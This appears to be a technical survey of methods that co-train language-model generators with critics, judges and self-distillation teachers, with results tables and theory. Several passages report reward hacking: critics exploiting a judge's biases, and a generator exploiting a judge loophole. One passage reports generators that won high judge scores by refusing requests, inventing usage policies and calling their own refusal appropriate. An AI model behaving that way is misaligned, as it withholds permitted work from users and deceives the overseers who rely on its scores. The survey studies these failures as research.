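Kim and colleagues co-trained a generator and a critic for creative writing and research reports, where no environment can calculate a score. They used gpt-oss-120B as the judge. It reads the request, the draft, the critique and the revision together, and rates four things:

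- whether the critique identifies a real weakness
- whether the revision follows the critique
- whether the criticised aspect improves
- whether the critique and the revision stay faithful to the request.

The judge then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, called TAIScore, which is the critic's reward. Suppose a critic asks for a more vivid setting, and the generator ignores the request but happens to fix a confusing ending. A reward based only on the story's quality would credit the critique for the improvement, whereas TAIScore is meant to give it little credit.

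Training ran for three rounds. In each round, the critic trained on 2,000 requests, writing four critiques per draft. The generator then revised new drafts using the updated critic's critiques. The same judge model, no longer shown the critiques, selected the revisions that improved on their drafts. Kim and colleagues used DPO to train the generator on 2,000 pairs, each containing a draft and its improved revision. For comparison, they trained other critics once, on 6,000 requests, and then trained the generator once on 6,000 pairs.

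The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The last column is the share of key points from a reference list that the model's research reports covered.

| Critic used to make the generator's training pairs | WritingBench | Key points covered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained generator) | 72.33 | 71.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B, frozen | 75.41 | 73.5 |
| 8B critic, rewarded for good critiques | 75.18 | 74.2 |
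| 8B critic, rewarded for good revisions | 75.63 | 74.4 |
| 8B critic, TAIScore, trained once | 75.96 | 75.2 |
| 8B critic, TAIScore, co-trained | 76.72 | 76.1 |

These scores are for first attempts, made without a critic. Before training, the generator's revisions with the TAIScore critic's advice averaged 75.11, so training on such revisions made its first drafts slightly better than the original model's revised ones.

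Co-training gave the best result on every measure, but it accounted for a small part of the total gain. Of the 4.39 points gained on WritingBench, 3.08 came from using a frozen critic that Kim and colleagues had not trained. Replacing it with the TAIScore critic added 0.55, and co-training added another 0.76. Some of the 3.08 points may not depend on critiques, because asking for an improved draft without giving a critique had raised the score by about a point. Kim and colleagues did not train a generator on pairs made that way.

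It is also unclear whether the critic's adaptation caused the 0.76-point difference. The co-trained generator was updated three times, each time on new drafts from its latest version, while the comparison generator was updated once, on drafts from the original model. The newer drafts could have helped even if the critic had not changed. Training the generator for three rounds with the critic frozen after the first would settle the question, but the paper includes no such run. Kim and colleagues report variation of about 0.14 points on WritingBench, but they measured it by sampling repeatedly from one trained model, so it does not include differences between training runs.

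A small human check supports the ranking. Three university students compared pairs of responses to 50 WritingBench requests without knowing which system had written which response. The majority preferred the co-trained generator to the one trained once in 36 cases and preferred the one trained once in 5, with 8 ties and one case without a majority. The generator trained once beat the untrained one by 42 to 3, and beat the generator trained with gpt-oss-120B's critiques by 35 to 7. The preference for co-training is stronger than a gap of 0.76 points would suggest, but this comparison covers one pair of trained models and one type of writing.

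### Critics fitted to other generators

If a generator needs a different critic as it learns, two different generators should also need different critics. Kim and colleagues tested this by training three critics from the same starting model, each to give feedback to a different generator. They then used each critic to make training pairs for Qwen3-8B.

| Generator the critic learned to advise | Qwen3-8B's gain on WritingBench | Score after training |
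|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.63 | 75.96 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.75 | 75.08 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +2.29 | 74.62 |

The matched critic was best, and the one fitted to the smaller model from the same family came second. Both mismatched critics did worse than the untrained gpt-oss-120B, which reached 75.41 with the same procedure, but they kept most of the gain over having no critic.

This is cleaner evidence than ECHO's frozen-critic runs, because all three critics had the same amount of training and differed only in the generator they were trained with. It supports the idea behind co-training only indirectly, though, because Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B differ far more than one generator does before and after a round of DPO. Even with that larger difference, performance fell by only 1.34 points, so using a critic that is one round out of date would probably reduce it much less.

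### RLAC's adversarial critic

ECHO rewards the critic when the generator does better, as do Kim and colleagues. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards the critic for catching the generator's mistakes.

They started from outputs that must meet many requirements at once. Every claim in a biography should be true, and a program should work on every valid input. Let R(x, y, c) be 1 if output y, written for request x, meets requirement c, and 0 if it doesn't. The output is fully correct only if the smallest value of R over all requirements is 1. Checking them all is expensive for a biography and impossible for a program, so a critic looks for the requirement most likely to fail. Training then aims for

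max over generators, min over critics, of the average of R(x, y, c)

where the critic chooses c after reading x and y. Suppose 18 of the 20 claims in a biography are true. A randomly chosen claim passes 90% of the time, but a perfect critic always picks one of the two false ones. The only way for the generator to pass reliably against such a critic is to write nothing false.

A separate validator decides whether the generator or the critic wins. For biographies, the critic names a sentence and a suspect claim in it, such as that Albert Einstein was born in New York City. The validator first confirms that the sentence contains the claim, which stops the critic from inventing errors. It then checks the claim against Wikipedia. For programs, the critic writes a test input, and the validator runs it through both the generated program and a reference program. If the outputs differ, the critic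 has found an error.

DPO trains both models on these verdicts, favoring generator outputs that passed the check and critic choices that exposed an error. The generator never receives the critic's comment or revises its output, so RLAC trains it only to produce first attempts and needs no critic at test time.

RLAC, an adversarial method, raised the share of correct claims (FactScore) in eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B from 0.653 to 0.889. FactTune-FS, which checks every claim, reached 0.867 with 438,949 checks, 5.7 times as many as RLAC's 76,800. The reduction in checks is more convincing than the difference in accuracy, which is small and was measured on biographies of only 50 people. RLAC also needs time to start working. FactScore first fell to 0.641, while the critic was still picking minor errors or true claims.

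Wu and colleagues used RLAC to train a program generator on 2,000 problems, with about 192,000 test runs. A method that ran all the available tests used about 22,000 problems and 7.86 million test runs. RLAC's average score over several benchmarks was 56.6%, compared with 55.9% for the exhaustive method and 55.1% for the generator before this training.

### Fixed and adapting critics in RLAC

Wu and colleagues also ran RLAC with a frozen critic. The table gives the average number of claims in eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-4B.

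| Critic | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained generator) | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Frozen | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| Adapting | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |

The generator got a higher FactScore with the frozen critic, partly because it made fewer claims. With the adapting critic, it made nearly four more correct claims and one more incorrect one. Which critic is better depends on whether a reader cares more about completeness or about avoiding errors.

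The results for the critics are clearer. Late in training, about 81% of the frozen critic's challenges failed to expose an error. About 82% of the generator's claims were correct by then, so challenging claims at random would have worked roughly as well. About 60% of the adapting critic's challenges failed, so it was still finding errors about twice as often as chance. This is good evidence of a critic going out of date, because it measures the critic directly and not just the generator's final score.

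The same thing happened more mildly with programs. Over three rounds, the share of the frozen critic's test inputs that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the adapting critic's share stayed above 39%. The choice of critic made very little difference to the generator. On HumanEval, a standard benchmark of 164 programming problems, it solved 92.1% after training with the frozen critic and 93.3% after training with the adapting one, a difference of two problems.

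### Co-training the scoring criteria

Co-training can also apply to the criteria a judge uses. In *EVOLM* (May 2026), Li, Xin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write both answers and a short list of marking criteria for each question. A frozen judge with 1.7 billion parameters scores the answers against the criteria. A list earns a high reward when it makes the judge score a better answer well above a worse one. To find such pairs without human labels, Li and colleagues assumed the generator's later answers were better than its earlier ones.

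With training, the criteria became easier for a small judge to apply. For a question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the untrained model listed general steps such as calculating the area correctly. The trained model assigned 80% of the marks to reaching the correct answer, 144.

In EvoLM, training the criteria and the answers together gave an average of 69.3% on 12 benchmarks, against 68.3% for training the criteria first and then freezing them. That gap is small compared with the spread among other co-trained versions, which used different settings and scored from 66.5% to 69.5%. Accuracy on a fixed test was a poor guide to usefulness in training. On RewardBench 2, a test of judges, a conventional reward model picked the better answer 86.4% of the time, against 46.0% for EvoLM's criteria, but the generator trained with the reward model averaged only 59.7% on the 12 benchmarks.

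*CAFE* (2026) also uses one model as both a search agent and its critic. It updates the critic with pairs from the agent's latest searches, and it trains the agent to decide when asking for feedback is worthwhile.

### What happens if the outside anchor is wrong

Two models trained only on each other's rewards could drift together towards any behaviour that is easy for both. To limit this drift, all of these designs include something that training does not change.

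| Method | Anchor | Tests that do not rely on the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| ECHO | The environment's official score | None |
| Kim and colleagues | gpt-oss-120B as judge | WritingBench's own evaluator, human preferences |
| RLAC, biographies | A fact checker based on Wikipedia | None |
| RLAC, programs | Reference programs written by a model | Standard programming benchmarks |
| EvoLM | A small frozen judge, and the assumption that later answers are better | Benchmarks with known answers |

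Updating the critic keeps it suited to the generator but does not correct the anchor. The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) observes that self-improving systems usually stop improving at a level that depends partly on how well they measure improvement.

Training with an anchor whose errors are random achieves little. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the generator's FactScore fell slightly, from 0.619 before training to 0.607 after.

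Consistent errors are worse, because both models learn from them. *No More Stale Feedback* acknowledges that if the reward is biased, the critic may learn to exploit the bias and the generator may inherit it. Suppose a judge overrates long stories. A critic that advises adding detail will earn high rewards, the generator will earn them too by following the advice, and the stories will grow longer without getting better. Co-training could do more harm here than ordinary reinforcement learning, because the critic steers the generator towards whatever the judge overrates.

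With an adversarial critic, a different risk is that both models learn from the validator's mistakes. If RLAC's validator marks a true claim as false because Wikipedia doesn't mention it, the critic learns to challenge such claims and the generator learns to leave them out. For programs, the reference solutions came from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which was also one of the two generators that Wu and colleagues trained. They kept only solutions that did almost perfectly on the original tests, but a mistake that those tests missed could appear in both the reference solution and the generator's program, and the validator would then detect no difference.

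EvoLM's assumption about later answers could reinforce itself. If the generator started getting worse in some consistent way, the criteria would come to reward whatever distinguished the newer answers, and the generator would move further in that direction. The benchmark results suggest that this did not happen on a large scale.

A flaw in the anchor matters only if the generator comes across it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) used a judge built to accept any answer that was not in the required box, even a wrong one. In one run, the generator began to exploit this at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. In another, it produced only 5 such answers in 76,800 attempts and never exploited the flaw. In a feedback loop, the generator can also learn of the flaw from a critic that finds it first.

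A strong judge can still have serious flaws. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate gpt-oss-120B, the model that Kim and colleagues use as their judge, and then used these small judges to train generators. Some of the generators earned very high scores from gpt-oss-120B itself by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that it supposedly broke, and adding an assessment that called the refusal appropriate. This worked even though Liu and colleagues had already added a rule against such manipulation to gpt-oss-120B's prompt. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1. In a creative-writing test with GPT-4.1 as judge, an 8-billion-parameter model won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

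Kim and colleagues checked their judge against a model from another company. Claude Opus 4.8 and gpt-oss-120B agreed on 77.9% of the pairs of revisions that both ranked, where guessing would give 50%. However, those revisions came from Qwen3-8B before training, and the trick that Liu and colleagues reported appeared only after long training against a judge, so agreement on ordinary writing doesn't show that the judge is safe to optimise against. The three students' preferences are better evidence, because the students read what the trained generators wrote and are unlikely to have preferred an invented refusal to a story.

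## Experiments and theory on feedback given in training but withheld at test

Most language model users want a good first answer and have no critic to help. REFINER's generator gained 5.7 points on first attempts after training with an oracle critic, but extra training could explain part of that gain. In February 2026, Song and colleagues made first-attempt accuracy the explicit goal of training with a critic and compared several ways to achieve it.

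Using reinforcement learning to maximise the sum of the rewards for the draft and the revision can raise that sum without improving drafts. An update makes an answer more probable only after the prompt that led to it, and for the revision "3 × 8 = 24, 24 − 5 = 19", that prompt contains the wrong draft and the comment about the operator. The generator therefore learns what to write after such a comment, which does not help a user who supplies only the question. The draft's reward also includes the revision's, so a wrong draft earns credit when it leads to a correct revision, and training favours correct drafts less strongly.

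### Training first attempts on revisions

One remedy is self-distillation, which trains the generator to produce its successful revisions from the question alone. The revision prompt includes an instruction to write a fresh solution that mentions neither the draft nor the critique, because the generator will learn to produce it without seeing either.

Strictly speaking, the update should correct for the fact that these answers came from a different prompt. The standard correction weights each answer by the ratio of its probability without the critique to its probability with it. Small differences at each token multiply into enormous ones over a long answer. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, Song and colleagues measured an average log ratio of 142, a factor of more than 10⁶¹. With weights that large, a few answers would dominate every update. Training was still unstable when they capped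 the weights, so they left the correction out and accepted some bias.

The simplest version of this idea fine-tunes the model only on correct revisions, as earlier work had done with revisions guided by human feedback. It did worse than self-distillation in these experiments, probably because the model learns nothing from wrong revisions, whereas self-distillation makes them less likely.

### Why the baseline matters

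GRPO would judge each revision by comparing it with its group's average. This fails when the critic is good, because if every revision in a group is right, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from that group. If revisions succeed 95% of the time, this happens in about 66% of groups of eight (0.95⁸). At a success rate of 99%, it happens in 92%.

Song and colleagues instead compare each revision with the average of the group's first attempts:

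advantage = reward of the revision − average reward of the first attempts

If 40% of first attempts and all eight revisions are correct, each revision has an advantage of +0.6 over the first-attempt baseline. The training signal disappears only when the first attempts are all correct too, and by then there is nothing left to teach. This baseline clearly beat the usual group average on both logic puzzles and competition mathematics.

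They also considered comparing each revision with its own draft. That would throw away every case in which both were right, and it would usually make the updates noisier, because a single draft's reward varies more than an average of eight.

### Training the generator to predict the critique

Their other remedy, feedback modelling, doesn't copy revisions into first attempts. The generator reads the question and its own draft, and supervised fine-tuning makes the critic's actual comment more probable as the next text. For the pens draft, the target would be "The operator in step 1 is incorrect." This training runs alongside reinforcement learning on both attempts:

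objective = expected reward of both attempts − λ × (loss on predicting the critique)

where λ sets the weight of the prediction task. A failed draft still comes with a critique, so the generator can learn from it even if the revision fails as well.

Learning to describe mistakes could also reduce them, because the generator and the predictor share weights. Whatever the network learns to recognise a wrong operator is also available when it writes an equation.

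### First attempts and revisions after training

The generator in these experiments was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the critic was a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The critic's prompt contained the question and the draft but not the correct answer, so it was not an oracle critic. But it was about 30 times larger than the generator, so some of what the generator learned may be knowledge from the critic's comments.

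The table shows accuracy in percent. Where there is an arrow, first-attempt accuracy is before it and revised accuracy is after it.

| Test | Untrained | Rewarding one attempt | Rewarding both | With self-distillation | With feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 → 11.9 | 37.3 | 35.2 → 63.6 | 80.2 → 89.6 | 88.0 → 91.0 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 → 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 → 83.6 | 83.0 → 89.2 | 90.5 → 97.6 |
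| Binary Matrix | 0.1 → 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 → 97.8 | 97.6 → 98.9 | 97.8 → 99.3 |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO | 37.6 → 58.3 | 52.6 | 52.3 → 69.2 | 54.8 → 72.5 | 56.7 → 77.1 |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 37.6 → 58.3 | 55.8 | 57.8 → 74.1 | 59.8 → 76.5 | 63.6 → 79.3 |

In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, the solver must work out which of five people always tell the truth and which always lie from what they say about one another. A generator rewarded for both attempts revised well, but its first attempts were no better than those of a generator trained without a critic. Both remedies more than doubled its first-attempt accuracy. Each puzzle test has 200 problems, so the standard error is about 3 points, far too small to explain differences of 40 points or more.

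In Shortest Path, the model must find a route through a small grid with obstacles. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the generator got stuck answering "infeasible" for every grid. This answer earns some reward because some grids have no route, but a generator that always gives it never learns which other answers would have worked. In one training example with the critic, the generator declared a grid infeasible after a single move, the critic pointed out that it could move down from there, and the generator found the route in its revision. Part of the large gain on this puzzle therefore comes from escaping the repeated "infeasible" answer on which the reward-only baseline was stuck.

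The gains on mathematics are much smaller. After training on the DAPO problem set, self-distillation beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 2.2 points on MATH500, and feedback modelling beat it by 4.1. After training on DeepMath, the leads were 4.0 and 7.8 points. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, every first-attempt score was below 9%, and the best improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning amounted to about one problem.

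The scores on revised answers show that the generator did not learn to apply most of the feedback on mathematics in its first attempt. After DAPO training that rewarded both attempts, a critique added 16.9 points on MATH500. It added 17.7 points with self-distillation and 20.4 with feedback modelling. If the generator had learned to apply the critic's advice unprompted, the gap between first and revised answers should have shrunk. On Knights and Knaves it did, from 28.4 points to 9.4 with self-distillation and 3.0 with feedback modelling. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the tests matched the training data. The test puzzles came from the same program as the training puzzles, while the mathematics tests came from other sources.

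Binary Matrix is an exception to the paper's general claim that rewarding both attempts does little to improve first attempts. The task is to find each cell's distance to the nearest zero in a grid of ones and zeros. First attempts reached 95.0% when both attempts earned rewards, compared with 12.5% when there was only one attempt. One possible explanation is that the untrained generator almost never solved these problems, critiques eventually led it to its first successes, and the procedure it learned in revisions was simple enough to carry over to first attempts. Learning from revisions can improve first attempts without a special objective, but results on the other two puzzles show that it doesn't do so reliably.

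Self-distillation worked better than feedback modelling for creative writing. On WritingBench, which covers a wide range of tasks, a generator trained only to write stories scored 6.71 out of 10 with self-distillation, 6.39 with feedback modelling and 5.92 with ordinary reinforcement learning.

### What the words of the critique contribute

Song and colleagues also ran a control that REFINER lacked. They replaced every critique with "Your previous answer was correct" or "Your previous answer was incorrect", and kept the drafts, revisions and rewards. Self-distillation then did clearly worse on first attempts on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500. The explanation in the critique therefore helped beyond the verdict and the extra attempt.

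When they rewarded both attempts without self-distillation, the same replacement made little difference to first attempts on Knights and Knaves. This fits their account, in which better feedback can't improve the first attempt if the training objective doesn't carry feedback over to it.

A generator trained to predict critiques, known as feedback modelling, can also write its own when no critic is available. Song and colleagues had such a generator answer, criticise itself and revise for up to five rounds. Accuracy rose for a few rounds and then levelled off. They also trained a generator to criticise itself using only the reward of the resulting revision. On mathematics, this training brought no clear benefit, but adding the prediction of the external critic's comments improved the revisions substantially. The generator therefore seems to learn something from a stronger critic's comments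 that it does not learn from rewards alone.

### A theory of why predicting critiques helps

Song and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for feedback modelling when successes are rare. Let ε be the share of the untrained generator's attempts that succeed. In the simplest form of policy-gradient learning, an attempt with no reward contributes nothing to the update. They prove that the ratio of signal to noise in any direction of the update is at most √ε. Finding even the sign of one component of the update takes a number of attempts proportional to 1/ε. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 30 attempts at the untrained success rate on Shortest Path and about 1,000 at the rate on Binary Matrix.

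More attempts would solve that problem, but they would not solve another. A network turns each question and answer into an internal representation, a long list of numbers. The few successful attempts may carry information about only some directions in which this representation could change. The informal theorem is that, early in training, rewards alone barely move the representation in the neglected directions, while predicting critiques does move it there. After T steps, in those directions:

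distance moved by rewards ≤ ρ × ε × (sum over the steps of √σₜ)

average squared distance moved by critiques = ρ²λ² × (T × c + T² × m²)

Here ρ is the step size and σₜ measures how much information the successful attempts carry about the neglected directions at step t. The average update from predicting critiques has size m in those directions, and c is the variance around that average. If successes are rare and uninformative, ε and σₜ are both small and the first distance stays close to zero, whereas the second does not depend on ε.

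The argument assumes that the attempts keep coming from the untrained generator, so it covers only the start of training. It also assumes that an answer's probability depends on the representation through a linear score with fixed weights. For critiques, m must be greater than zero, meaning the generator's predicted comments differ systematically from the critic's in ways that involve the neglected directions. The critiques must also vary enough for c to cover all those directions.

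Moving the representation does not necessarily increase the reward, and Song and colleagues say they do not prove that it does. The term T × c is the drift that noisy updates produce by themselves, so even random comments could move the representation. The theory explains how critiques could teach a network something that rare successes cannot, but the evidence that they do comes from the experiments.

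### SDPO, in which the generator grades its own tokens

Self-distillation in Song and colleagues' version waits for a revision and then rewards or penalises the whole text. In January 2026, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, had introduced a method called SDPO that needs no revision. It takes the draft that the generator has already written and calculates the probability of each token twice, once with only the question in the prompt and once with the feedback added. The model without the feedback is the student, and the same model with the feedback is the teacher. Each token's advantage is

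advantage = log(probability with feedback ÷ probability without feedback)

Suppose the generator gave "+" a probability of 0.9 when it wrote "3 + 8", but gives it only 0.1 once its context includes the feedback that the operator in step 1 is incorrect. The advantage of "+" is log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2. If the probability of "×" in that position rises from 0.05 to 0.85, its advantage is about +2.8, even though the draft never contained it. The probability of the preceding "3" barely changes, so its advantage is close to zero. GRPO would give every token in the wrong draft, including the correct ones, the same negative advantage.

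SDPO then shifts the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every position. This takes one extra pass over the draft but generates no extra text, so it adds little compute to training.

In programming tasks, the feedback is the error message or failed test. If the generator solved the same problem in another attempt, SDPO adds that attempt to the teacher's prompt as an example solution. In tasks without error messages, such as multiple-choice science questions, the successful attempt is the only feedback.

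### SDPO's results

On 131 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. Across tests of science and tool use with two models, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. In biology, however, SDPO finished about 3 points behind GRPO with both models.

SDPO's answers were also less than a third as long as GRPO's on average. In one chemistry example, the GRPO-trained model wrote 5,549 tokens, including "Wait" 25 times, and chose the wrong option. The SDPO-trained model chose the right one in 764 tokens.

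Hübotter and colleagues varied what the teacher saw on the programming problems. The table shows the teacher's accuracy when it wrote its own answers before any training, and the student's accuracy with no feedback in its prompt after 60 training steps.

| Feedback in the teacher's prompt | Teacher before training (%) | Student after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Error message or failed test | 32.5 | 39.9 |
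| Successful attempt | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Both | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| Both, and the student's draft | 39.3 | 44.5 |

With error messages alone, the student did not score above GRPO's 41.2%, although GRPO had 80 steps to reach that score. Adding error messages to a successful attempt raised the student's score by 5.7 points but left the teacher's accuracy almost unchanged. So the teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to how much a student can learn from it. A teacher that can't write a better program may still lower the probability of the line that caused an error.

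Showing the teacher the original draft made results worse, although a critic's comment is usually hard to understand without the draft. The teacher produced a program with the same test output as the draft in 30% of cases when it was shown the draft, compared with 10% when it wasn't. SDPO needs the draft in the prompt less, because the teacher already processes the draft when it recalculates the token probabilities.

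Hübotter and colleagues averaged each answer's token advantages into a single number to test whether the gain came from the feedback or from grading each token separately. This version lost part of the gain but still beat GRPO, so both contributed.

The teacher's weights change during training, since it is the same model as the student. When the teacher followed the student without delay, training broke down and accuracy never rose above 36.1%. When it followed slowly, accuracy reached 49.3% or 50.6%, depending on the method. A teacher frozen at its starting weights reached 48.8%, so in these experiments an outdated teacher lowered accuracy by less than two points.

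SDPO depends on how well the model uses feedback in its prompt. It did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B, and only slightly better with the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. Combining the two kinds of advantage helped the 0.6-billion-parameter model but slightly reduced accuracy at 8 billion parameters, perhaps because the larger model's judgement of individual tokens is more reliable than a single reward for the whole answer.

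The teacher's grading can help even when the teacher can't solve the problem. In a separate experiment, Hübotter and colleagues trained the model on one very hard programming problem at a time, using the error messages from each failure, until it found a solution. Over nine such problems, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for independent attempts and 35.6% for attempts that kept the earlier feedback in the prompt. The teacher's initial accuracy was exactly zero on 78% of the hard problems in this experiment, so self-distillation on whole revisions would have had no correct revision to copy there.

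### How a better teacher can make the student worse

SDPO assumes that moving a student towards a better teacher improves the student. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, June 2026) proved that this assumption can fail even in a very simple case.

The problem lies in how SDPO measures the distance between student and teacher. Reverse KL divergence, its basic measure, averages the log ratio of their probabilities over the student's own answers:

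reverse KL = sum over answers of student × log(student ÷ teacher)

The proof uses a natural-gradient step, an idealised update that controls how far the output probabilities move instead of how far the weights move. With a step of size η, each answer's probability changes by

change = −η × student × (log(student ÷ teacher) − reverse KL)

An answer loses probability if its log ratio is above the average and gains probability if it is below. The table applies this rule to an invented question with three possible answers. The last column is for the remedy Agrawal and colleagues propose.

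| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | Change with reverse KL | Change with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 | +0.39η | +0.45η |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.01 | −1.15η | −0.59η |
| Bad | 0 | 0.30 | 0.44 | +0.77η | +0.14η |
| Average reward | | 0.40 | 0.555 | −0.19η | +0.155η |

The teacher is clearly better, with an average reward of 0.555 against the student's 0.40. But it almost never gives the mediocre answer, which the student gives 60% of the time. The log ratio for that answer is log 60, or about 4.1, so the update moves a lot of probability from it to the other answers. The rule scales each answer's gain by how often the student already gives it. The bad answer starts three times as probable as the excellent one and gains twice as much. With η = 0.1, the student's average reward falls from 0.40 to about 0.38.

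The damage would be temporary if the teacher never changed. With repeated small steps, this student's average reward would fall to about 0.37, recover, and eventually reach the teacher's 0.555. In self-distillation, though, the teacher is usually a version of the student and changes with it, so recovery is not guaranteed. The objection also applies to Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that Hübotter and colleagues adopted to make SDPO more stable.

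The example needs a teacher that rejects an acceptable answer much more firmly than a bad one, and it doesn't show how often this happens in real training. Most of SDPO's updates must have been helpful, given its large gains. In Agrawal and colleagues' runs, however, SDPO's biology results declined markedly after about 100 steps, which is consistent with their warning.

### A remedy that moves straight towards the teacher

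Their alternative, DistIL, replaces reverse KL with forward cross-entropy:

loss = −(sum over tokens of teacher × log student)

This weights each token by the teacher's probability. The natural-gradient step then moves the student in a straight line towards the teacher, so each probability changes by η × (teacher − student). The average reward changes by η times the teacher's average reward minus the student's, so it rises whenever the teacher has the higher average reward. In the example, it rises by 0.155η.

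The guarantee holds only if the step is small, the student's weights can produce the required change in probabilities, and the partial answers on which the student trains stay the same during the step. The version that Agrawal and colleagues tested only approximates this, because it uses ordinary reinforcement-learning updates and matches only 100 tokens at each position. Forward cross-entropy needs only samples of the teacher's output, so the teacher can be a person or a model whose probabilities are not available.

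DistIL also changes how early tokens receive credit. In SDPO, a token's advantage reflects only the teacher's score for that token. An early token can score well and still lead to a position where the student's and teacher's predictions differ greatly. DistIL adds up the differences later in the answer and lowers the probability of the earlier tokens that led to them.

Agrawal and colleagues constructed a two-step problem to show that ignoring later disagreement matters. The student has three first moves, a, b and c, and can't fully match the teacher after a. Token-by-token training gives each move a probability of 1/3. Training that counts later disagreement lowers a to 1/5 and raises b and c to 2/5 each. Since the reward is 1 for b and 0 otherwise, the student's average reward rises from 1/3 to 2/5. But the teacher also chooses b only a third of the time, so the student gains by departing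 from the teacher's first-move probabilities. If the reward had been for a instead, the same training would have lowered the average reward from 1/3 to 1/5. The example proves that ignoring later disagreement can reduce reward, but not that counting it always helps.

The table shows average accuracy on four science subjects, taking each method's best result within five hours of training.

| Training | Qwen3-8B (%) | Olmo3-7B (%) |
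|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 28.4 |
| GRPO | 71.1 | 62.7 |
| SDPO | 73.0 | 68.8 |
| DistIL | 76.1 | 71.9 |

DistIL leads SDPO by 3.1 points with both models. Hübotter and colleagues' SDPO runs give averages within a point of those in the table, so the baseline looks fair. The two groups' results for single subjects differ by up to 6.8 points, which makes DistIL's lead in any one subject less certain. The lead was smaller on LiveCodeBench, at 48.2% against 46.7%.

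The hardest test used 738 mathematics problems that the base model had little or no chance of solving by itself, with a correct solution as the feedback. GRPO learned nothing because every attempt failed. Qwen3-4B scored 50.3% on AIME 2025 before training. Fine-tuning it directly on the solutions lowered its score to 43.1%, while DistIL, which put the same solutions in the teacher's prompt, raised it to 55.3%. SDPO scored 49.6%, and OPSD, another self-distillation method, scored 51.5%.

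In this experiment OPSD used forward KL divergence, which differs from DistIL's forward cross-entropy only by a term that the student can't affect, so the two losses push the student in the same direction at each token. DistIL's 3.8-point lead over OPSD must therefore come from something else, most likely the credit it gives early tokens for later disagreement. Removing that credit also lowered DistIL's accuracy in a direct test on materials science. The credit may thus explain more of DistIL's success than the proof about reverse KL does.

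### Feedback only where rewards fail, and a trained teacher

The developers of these methods ran their own comparisons with GRPO. *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used several of the methods as baselines for a new one, training Qwen2.5-7B-Base on 4,000 mathematics problems. Averaged over eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning, GRPO scored 39.6%, Song and colleagues' feedback modelling 39.1%, SDPO 38.8%, and Critique-GRPO, which adds revised answers to GRPO's groups, 42.8%. A method's inventors usually tune it more carefully than a rival group does, but the results suggest that the large gains on puzzles and programming do not necessarily extend to mathematics.

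MulFeRL itself scored 46.3%. It uses feedback only when every attempt in a group has failed, because GRPO gives no training signal there. The critic writes one comment on the whole group, the training program inserts it into the generator's reasoning, and the generator tries again. If only some of the new attempts succeed, GRPO compares the new attempts with one another as usual. If all of them succeed, MulFeRL compares them with the failures of the previous round, which is another way to handle groups in which every revision is right.

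MulFeRL keeps the comment in the context of the successful attempts during the update, so it doesn't train the generator to produce them from the question alone. Because it still scores high, it is a second case, after Binary Matrix, in which learning from revisions seems to have improved first attempts without a special objective. This may be partly because MulFeRL gives feedback only on problems that the generator can't yet solve.

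*Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* also trains the teacher. SDPO relies on the model's existing ability to interpret feedback, and without such training, the teacher may help less and less as the student improves. Variational policy distillation alternates between two updates of the same weights. First, the teacher, which has the feedback in its prompt, learns to make successful attempts more probable and failed ones less probable, while staying close to the current student. Then the student, without the feedback, learns to match the improved teacher token by token.

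The method beat both GRPO and earlier self-distillation on science questions and programming. It delayed the collapse that tends to occur in self-distillation on difficult mathematics and when training started from a base model that had not learned to follow instructions, but ordinary reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards still worked best in both cases.

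## Comparisons of human and trained feedback providers

Most of the critics described so far were models or programs, but a person can also give feedback, in at least four roles: writing comments that a generator trains on, replacing the critic at test time, writing or rating critiques that a critic learns from, and complaining to a chatbot as an ordinary user. Researchers have tested these roles separately, on different tasks and with different generations of models, so success in one role is only weak evidence of success in another.

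### People who write comments for the generator to train on

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) describes an early method with three steps. First, a person comments on an output, and a model writes many revisions with the comment in its prompt. Second, a program converts the comment and each revision into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picks the revision whose list is closest to the comment's. This works because comments often describe what a better text would contain. Third, fine-tuning trains a model to produce that revision from the original input alone, so the finished model needs no comments.

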